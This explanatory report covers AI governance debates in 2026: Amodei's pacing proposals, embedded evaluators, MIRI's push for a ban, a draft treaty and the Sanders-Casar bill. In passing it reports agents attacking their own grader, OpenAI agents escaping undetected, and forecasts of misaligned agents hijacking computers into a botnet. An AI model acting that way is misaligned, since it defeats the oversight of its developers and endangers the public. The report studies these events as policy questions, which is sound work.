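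The signatories' one request was for the US government to support "an international effort" to create the technical tools and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not list any tools, but these might include ways for one country to verify how much computing power another is using for AI research.

The statement is far milder than the 2023 letter. It does not call for a pause or even an immediate slowdown, sets no limit on any model, and requires nothing from the signatories' employers. But it had more support from people running frontier research, including Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

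Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and now ran Safe Superintelligence, signed too. He added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse." John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for everyone to slow the race because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

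The signatories knew more than most outsiders about how much research AI was doing, which makes their warning somewhat more credible. But they also had reasons to describe their own work as momentous, and signing the statement required no sacrifice, so it doesn't show how much they would be willing to slow down.

### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models and progress would "still seem fast". He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and letting outsiders confirm that this had been done.

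He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought that within six to twelve months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not see the incident as OpenAI's failure alone, since other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less serious ones.

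Anthropic had stated the first reason in advance, which it had not done with its reason for the February revision. In 2024 it wrote that AI might speed up AI research so much that nobody could keep up with the risks, and it made this a threshold in its policy. By September 2026 Amodei thought this was starting to happen. His forecast about a botnet is less well supported, because he did not explain how he arrived at six to twelve months.

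Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside experts roughly the access that its employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks sometimes have supervisors working inside them in the same way.
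2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. Some agreements would need government support because they are legally difficult. Competition law, for example, often forbids rivals to agree on holding back their products.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

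Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down, because a company can train a dangerous model as quickly as it likes while an evaluator watches. But the later steps depend on the first, because a company will not hold back if it cannot tell whether its rivals are holding back too.

### Would a pause have been useless in 2023?

Amodei explained why he supported slowing down now but had not when the Future of Life Institute asked for it in 2023. He wrote that the idea had "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent, and he compared studying alignment on them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two of research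 on them could greatly reduce the danger.

Nora Belrose and others had made similar arguments in the 2023 debate on pausing. The Hugging Face incident supports those arguments, because researchers can study a group of agents that attacks its own grader and learn things they could not have learned from GPT-4.

But the 2023 letter proposed using the time for more than laboratory research. It also asked for shared safety rules and new regulators, and work on these did not require more capable models. Three years later, the employees complained in their statement that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down. In his essay on policy that June, Amodei argued that rules written in 2023 would have missed the real dangers. That is a reason to expect mistakes in early rules, but an agency that started in 2023 would have had three years to find and correct them.

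His statements from 2023 also fit poorly with the claim. In July he acknowledged in testimony to Congress that safety tests might have to slow AI down. Anthropic's policy that September was based on the assumption that the company could use a pause to catch up on its safeguards. Neither statement endorsed the letter's immediate pause, so he did not contradict himself. He had supported stopping when a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, and he thought GPT-4 was far from that point.

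Holly Elmore warned in 2023 against trying to save a pause for later. Amodei published his essay after the acceleration he feared had begun, when there was no law in place that could slow it. On timing, at least, Elmore's objection has held up better than Amodei's position.

### The first responses

Sam Altman replied within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, called it a rare moment of public agreement between fierce competitors. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

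Musk had signed the 2023 letter, so his agreement was less of a change than Altman's. In 2025, Altman had told the Senate that strict prior approval would be disastrous. Agreeing to evaluators does not commit him to prior approval, however, and neither man named a model he would delay. Grech (2026) observed in *Dario Is Right* that both went quiet after President Trump attacked the idea two days later. Trump had already argued that pacing would give China an advantage.

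The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the companies set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public, with talk of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company in the lead has less to lose if everyone slows down at the same rate. Karpf's objection applies most strongly to voluntary agreements between companies, and less to a law that Congress writes and an agency enforces, which Amodei proposed in November.

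### Evaluators inside Anthropic

By mid-October Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October it announced that a team from METR had started work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

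METR published two assessments three weeks later. In one, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR, an outside team with inside access, publicly disagreed with the company on an important question. It thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

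The other assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its main result, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and it thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It found no obstacle that would stop the pace from increasing further. This is much better evidence for Amodei's first reason than Claude's share of the code is. A doubled pace is still a long way from an AI that builds its successor unaided, but it is close to Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model, and the company soon said that it had met its threshold.

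Readers could not check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible aim for a company that wants AI to slow down, but the cuts also protect its trade secrets. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions and to say when they depended on evidence it could not publish. The public therefore has to trust METR where it previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement, although Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators. In June, it had suggested that government should assign them at random when the stakes were high.

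### Five principles for a law

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess a new frontier model each time they began to train it or to use it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests.
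3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build future ones. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** For this, Amodei favoured blocking models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

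The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, after a well-defined process. Anthropic's June framework dealt mainly with deployment, so this was a considerable step towards licensing. The broader power also fits the danger better, because if AI is doing a company's research, a model can have its greatest effect before any customer has seen it.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei did not want to forbid companies from using AI to filter data or speed up calculations on their chips, which they have done for years. But he thought it would be dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor, which would build the next, with no person understanding any of them. A waiting period gives people time to study each model before it shapes the one after it. Its effect depends heavily on how "significantly more capable" is interpreted, because a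 company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

Amodei wanted states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they complied. An earlier draft bill by Anthropic, leaked in the autumn, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no bill. The November essay was closer than the draft to what Anthropic had said in June.

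Amodei still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that he believed it was possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed that. His position is hard to reconcile with the June report, which called for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. Someone can want that option and hope never to use it, but it is of little use if pausing is infeasible.

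### How much time would this buy?

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists steps Anthropic took without waiting for a law. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It planned to use the time to protect the weights better and improve alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied. It stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. It also adopted a waiting period, starting at 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) also reported.

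These steps closely resemble the 2023 promise. Anthropic waited because its safeguards were not yet good enough for what it wanted to build or sell. The February policy probably did not require this, because rivals were close behind and nobody had shown that all of them had strong safeguards. Anthropic had argued that stopping on its own could make the world less safe, but it evidently thought a six-week wait was acceptable.

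Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would give up half its lead. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this estimate is probably slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers would keep working during those weeks and could apply what they learned to the later run.

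Lifland expected more from waiting periods, because they recur with every new model. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delays are modest partly because researchers can still use the previous model while they wait.

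A two-month delay is far short of the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger. His fifth principle might provide the rest of that time, but only if regulators can tell whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and Lifland doubts that anyone can do this reliably. Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. It also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so it wants to pause immediately and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If Amodei is right that careful work can make the risks very small within a year or two, a domestic law might be enough.

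### The race to the top

Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the assumption behind the whole essay, Amodei's long-standing argument that Anthropic can start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei now conceded that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic was therefore racing towards superintelligence so that it could also lead a race on safety, and was drawing others into both. That is a poor trade-off if even the best company's safety practices are "woefully inadequate", as he believes. He also noted that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

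Mowshowitz also complained that Amodei asserts without argument that skilled and moderately cautious developers can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks this is largely true of current systems but not of superintelligence. He still supported Amodei on state laws and liability, and agreed that the United States was far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

Some evidence supports the race to the top. OpenAI and DeepMind wrote safety policies after Anthropic did, and Altman promised to admit evaluators within hours of reading that Anthropic would do so. But rivals can also follow Anthropic when it weakens its commitments. When it dropped its promise to pause even if others did not, it gave them a reason never to make such a promise. Constantin noted that the day before Amodei's second essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini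 models.

### What outsiders can check

Only the first of the three steps in the September essay was well under way by early December. The White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which was a small start on the third step. Congress had not passed a law allowing companies to coordinate on pace or requiring them to slow down. Some of Anthropic's own measures are easier for outsiders to verify than others.

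| Measure | Progress by early December 2026 | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR's team at work since October, with two assessments published | The conclusions, but not most of the key evidence |
| Pause in general releases | Some launches late | Whether a new model is on sale, but not whether the classifiers have improved enough |
| Delay to pretraining | Start moved from November to January | Nothing directly |
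| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Adopted as an experiment | Nothing directly |
| More staff on safety | Dozens moved earlier, and more than 100 moving | Nothing directly |
| Internal security | More than 18,000 problems fixed, by Anthropic's count | Nothing directly |

METR's team could in principle check the last four from inside the company, since confirming that a company keeps its commitments is part of an embedded evaluator's job. The delay to pretraining is the hardest to judge, because someone would have to know when Anthropic would have started otherwise. In January, the company must decide whether its security and alignment work has gone well enough to begin pretraining, and that outcome will be easier to see. Anthropic has not published a standard for that decision. If it published one before January, METR could report whether the company had met it.

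## MIRI: from building AI to seeking a ban

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) originally planned to create superintelligence themselves, but since 2024 they have campaigned for a worldwide halt to its development because they think nobody knows how to make it safe. Anthropic, by contrast, delayed its next model by several weeks so that it could build the model more safely.

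### The founding aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he co-founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he wrote that he had expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what was right and then do it. If that were true, safety would need little separate work, and more people would die with every year of delay.

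He dropped this assumption within a few years. He came to think that an AI would use its intelligence to pursue whatever goal it had, and that it could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it. He concluded that the AI he had originally planned could have killed everyone if he had succeeded in building it. The institute turned to the problem of giving an AI good goals, and changed its name to MIRI in 2013.

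In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, who then ran the organisation, wrote that in 1998 even people who later became serious thinkers about AI, including Yudkowsky, said things that now sound confused. One of his examples is the argument that an AI smart enough to kill everyone would also be smart enough to see that it shouldn't.

MIRI adopted its new aim because Yudkowsky had changed his mind about a factual question, not because it had turned against the technology itself. Soares still thought that never building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a tragedy comparable to extinction.

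### Secret research, 2018 to 2020

By 2018 MIRI believed that researchers did not understand alignment well enough even to state the problem properly. Soares called the remedy "deconfusion" and used infinity as an example. At ten he was confused about why eight plus infinity is still infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians had found. MIRI wanted to find equally clear concepts for what it means to aim an AI at a goal.

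MIRI was in a hurry because people can build an intelligent system without understanding it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control. Training might similarly produce a capable AI whose goals differ from the ones its developers selected for.

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

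MIRI's main worry was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds for each result, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, though nobody could have predicted this when the theory was new. MIRI could not tell which kind of discovery it would make, so it preferred to wait before publishing.

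Soares also argued that secrecy helped people think. Some researchers had been avoiding promising ideas because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas were safe to publish. When MIRI held retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private, researchers reported thinking more freely. Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished ideas, and explaining them took time away from research.

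Nick Bostrom had argued two years earlier that sharing safety techniques was clearly good unless it also revealed too much other information. MIRI thought this exception might cover much of its work. MIRI had no product to protect and expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, so a commercial motive for secrecy is much less plausible than in OpenAI's case.

MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Donors and potential recruits would have less work to judge it by, and outside researchers could not build on its results and would offer less criticism. In December 2020 it reported that the secret projects had progressed more slowly than it had hoped and that its leaders were looking for other approaches. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the ideas were wrong or would have improved with more criticism.

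### From research to campaigning

In 2018 MIRI insisted that it was not trying to influence anyone. It thought plenty of others were doing outreach and that its own strength was research. As late as 29 November 2023, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a US Senate forum that MIRI studied "the technical challenges involved in making smarter-than-human AI systems safe" (Bourgon 2023, *Written statement*).

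Five weeks later MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons: MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and "relatively speaking" more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) attributes this "glimmer of hope" to the release of ChatGPT, which had led many more people, including policymakers, to discuss extinction seriously.

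In May 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated MIRI's objective as "Shut it Down", meaning the major powers should end frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky had already demanded this under his own name in TIME in 2023. By December 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

MIRI's work changed too. A member of its new communications team, replying to a forum post by Roko, wrote that the organisation also had a new technical governance team and did much less alignment research than before. It did some work in Washington, but US law limits how much a charity can lobby. One reader who welcomed the new strategy wondered, in a comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, whether staff hired for their technical skill could do such different work.

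MIRI's underlying fear had hardly changed since 2018, but it had revised its estimates of what research and politics could achieve. Revising its estimate of research required it to admit that its own research programme had not succeeded.

### The book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody chooses exactly what a system will want. As with evolution, training would probably leave a superintelligence wanting strange things that had merely accompanied success. Most of the futures it preferred would have no place for humans, and it would be able to bring them about. They add that engineers could not learn from the first serious failure, as they usually do, because it would kill everyone.

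Nora Belrose pointed out in the 2023 pause debate that developers can read and edit a network's connections. This challenges the comparison with evolution, which could only select among whole organisms. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that reading billions of numbers is very different from understanding what they do. Much therefore depends on how quickly researchers learn to interpret those numbers. The title of their book also claims far more certainty than an argument from analogy can support, though someone who put the chance of extinction at 20% might still want a ban.

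### A draft treaty

MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of more capable general AI until it could continue safely. People could keep using existing models. The main provisions are:

- **Training:** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers can carry out smaller runs above 10²² operations only under monitoring.
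- **Chips:** Anyone who owns more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a registered facility.
- **Research:** Countries prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.
- **Verification:** Inspectors track chips and check how their owners use them. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers help to find secret projects.
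- **Enforcement:** Countries can respond to a dangerous violation with sanctions, then sabotage, and in the last resort by physically disabling the facility.

The training limit is low enough that the largest Llama 2 model, from 2023, would barely have been legal, and DeepSeek's R1 used about three times the limit.

The limits on chips and training support each other. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the owner of one small unregistered cluster could not do much. But a hundred such clusters could finish in under three weeks if the connections between them did not slow them down, so inspectors would have to know where nearly all the chips were.

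### Objections to the treaty

Better algorithms would be harder to stop than hidden chips. As training methods improve, a cluster below the legal limit could eventually produce a dangerous model. The treaty therefore covers research too, but inspectors cannot easily find new ideas, which don't require a data centre. The governance team thinks its rules would be enough if governments adopted them immediately, but concedes that progress in AI could make them less effective. By that reasoning, the rapid progress of 2026 has probably weakened the rules since the team wrote them.

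The team also admits that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that they start by building the legal and technical means to halt AI, so that they can act quickly if they change their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments have so far avoided the nuclear war many people once expected. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate to survive, but in that case everyone had seen what a nuclear bomb could do. President Trump does not see superintelligence as a shared danger. In September 2026 he told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

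Other critics fear the power that enforcement would give to governments. Belrose warned in 2023 that a worldwide pause might lead to permanent tyranny. The hardware rules are fairly modest, because they would not cover ordinary computers and could work much like the controls on nuclear material. The research ban is more intrusive, since officials would decide which ideas about AI people may pursue.

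One advantage of the treaty over the plans for a single international AI project is that no government would get a stronger AI with which to dominate the others. But the coalition's leaders could threaten to bomb other countries' data centres, and they would need to provide convincing evidence that they were obeying the rules themselves.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, joined MIRI in calling for a ban when it published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments would lift only once there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the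 former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, as reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

Companies could have waited for the 2023 letter's deadline to pass, but this prohibition might last for decades. The second condition also goes beyond safety. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but most people didn't want it, the ban would remain.

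The statement does not define superintelligence, limit any training run, or specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away could sign it and still oppose every rule in MIRI's treaty. This vagueness made such a broad list of signatories possible, but the signatures are therefore weak evidence of support for an enforceable ban.

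### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, tried to turn the demand into law. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

They cited largely recent events as their reasons. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the escape of OpenAI's agents that July and criticises the company for taking nearly two weeks to discover it. It also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to honour them. It does not mention that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise in February.

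The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as many people define it.

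The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also temporarily pause the development of systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. That threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's treaty, so developers could still have trained a model like R1. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Politicians could therefore influence how long it lasted. A Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders might prolong it, while a president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the posts with people who would write lenient rules.

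After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. This is a strict form of the licensing that Sam Altman proposed in 2023. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

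### Who supported it

The sponsors publicised support for the ban from individual employees of AI companies that might try to build superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe.

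Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right", Roll Call reported. Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The Alliance had also opposed the Obernolte-Trahan draft that June, so it wanted more than transparency in return for preemption but less than a ban.

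Opponents of the bill stressed the benefits it would sacrifice. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued in ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar also hoped for medical breakthroughs and said the bill would not pause all AI. Existing models and specialised systems might provide some of these breakthroughs, but Castro is right that a long ban would mean losing real benefits. People who put the chance of catastrophe very low have good reason to reject it.

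Some critics objected to the United States stopping before other countries had agreed to stop. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Sanders compared this diplomacy to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan did not disarm first. MIRI's treaty is closer to that precedent because it would bind the United States and China at the same time.

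The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), it mainly showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

### Would it ban existing AI?

The bill's broadest provision concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics". It defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, help design weapons of mass destruction, and automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

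The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw the frontier models of 2026. It quotes the bill's sponsors, who had said that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are among the traits the bill lists. The criminal penalties would also apply to people who broke the law recklessly, without intending to.

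Reason's reading is persuasive, and it also matters for open-weight models. Some advocates of a halt would let people keep the models they have already downloaded. But if one of those models could deceive humans, a ban on possession would seem to make its owner a criminal, even if the owner had never used that ability.

There is good reason to regulate the precursors to superintelligence, since nobody may be able to enforce the bill once superintelligence exists, but that does not require such a low threshold. Congress could set a minimum level for each ability, or exempt existing models while forbidding stronger ones. The sponsors would then have to decide how much deception or automated research is too much, and there is no accepted test for that.

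### Banning or pacing

Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Sanders introduced the bill eleven days after Dario Amodei called for pacing, while technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. Stan quotes Sanders as saying that people racing towards a cliff "don’t just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes".

| Proposal | What it would stop | When development could resume |
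|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty (2025) | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | When it can continue safely |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Sanders-Casar bill (2026) | Superintelligence and its listed precursors; for a time, systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Never for superintelligence; after new rules and approval for other advanced AI |
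| Amodei's pacing law (2026) | Models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities | As soon as the safeguards are good enough |

Amodei expects careful companies to build superintelligence, and wants them to have more time between models. MIRI thinks this would only postpone disaster, because no company has a method that would work on a system smarter than its makers, and practice on weaker systems may not reveal what will go wrong. Amodei thinks practice on current models will make later ones safe. If he is right, a long ban would give up enormous benefits for little extra safety, but if MIRI is right, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would make almost no difference.

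The two approaches come closest on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November, the day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, Casar posted "Ban RSI". He then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans, according to Reason. Amodei's speed limit would regulate the same activity by making companies wait before using a new model to build its successor.

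Casar said his September bill showed how such a ban could work, but the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrower law would need to define it, and Congress would have to decide how much of a company's research an AI may do before the company breaks the law.

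## Evidence, interest and community as explanations

MIRI says it turned to campaigning because it had lost hope in its research and become slightly more optimistic about governments. Like this one, most explanations of why advocates change position come from the advocates themselves, who may not know all their motives or may not want to publish them.

Advocates may change their positions because they learn something new about AI, because a demand has become easier or harder to win, or because money is at stake. A group's position can also shift when people join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

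| Explanation | When positions should change | In which direction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence about AI | Soon after a surprising result or incident | Stricter if AI looks more dangerous than expected, looser if it looks less so | The change came first, or went the opposite way from the evidence |
| Political chances | After an election, a veto or a jump in public attention | Towards what can pass, while the stated aim stays the same | The new demand has less chance of passing than the old one |
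| Commercial or funding interest | When the speaker's market position or source of money changes | Towards whatever earns or saves the speaker money | The change predictably costs the speaker money |
| Membership | When people join, leave or split off | Towards the views of those who now belong | The same individuals changed their minds |

Timing alone rarely shows which explanation is right. Within a few months of its release in late 2022, ChatGPT had given people new evidence about AI, attracted politicians' attention, opened a large market and drawn newcomers into AI safety. Any of the explanations in the table could therefore account for an advocate's change of position in the spring of 2023.

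The direction of a shift is more useful for telling these explanations apart. Sam Altman turned against prior approval when he thought AGI was near, so politics or business explains his change better than new evidence does. Politics and business are hard to separate for a company, because opposing regulation is easier under a government that dislikes it. They are easier to separate for a group like Encode, which had no model to sell when it moved from supporting licensing to supporting transparency rules.

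Commercial interest is the easiest explanation to fit to any position a company takes. If a company wants lighter rules, critics can say it is saving money, and if it wants stricter ones, they can say it is shutting out competitors or improving its reputation. To test the explanation, someone has to work out which rule would profit the company before looking at which one it supports.

### What policy experts saw

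For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about industry influence on US policy. They spoke to experts in government, research institutes and think tanks, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

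Most of these experts feared weak rules or none, whereas public accusations of regulatory capture often assume that big companies want heavy rules to keep out small rivals. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run might cost a billion dollars. On this view, a company's interests would ordinarily explain a shift from supporting strict rules to supporting light ones more easily than a call for stricter rules.

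In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, ahead of direct advocacy, which came up in 13. Companies set the agenda when they decide which questions politicians discuss or when they offer their own practices as the default. The experts' examples included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. California's SB 53 later turned some voluntary commitments into law, much as the experts had expected.

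A former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues a subtler kind of influence, in which companies can back people whose sincere convictions already suit them instead of paying anyone to adopt a new opinion. Money can therefore change which opinions the public hears even if every speaker is sincere.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and they deliberately left out cases where industry influence might benefit the public. They also finished before the fight over SB 1047, so the interviews cannot explain later changes. They did observe that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) reports the same impression.

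If that is right, some apparent changes of position are only changes in what a company is willing to say publicly. Outsiders can rarely check whether this is the case. OpenAI's founding emails show how far private views can differ from public promises, but most of the emails came out only because Elon Musk sued.

### Looking for capture in documents

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They examined 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaigners and others had sent to US agencies. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. This is good evidence against one route to regulatory capture, but the study doesn't cover the private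 meetings and dinners that Wei's experts described.

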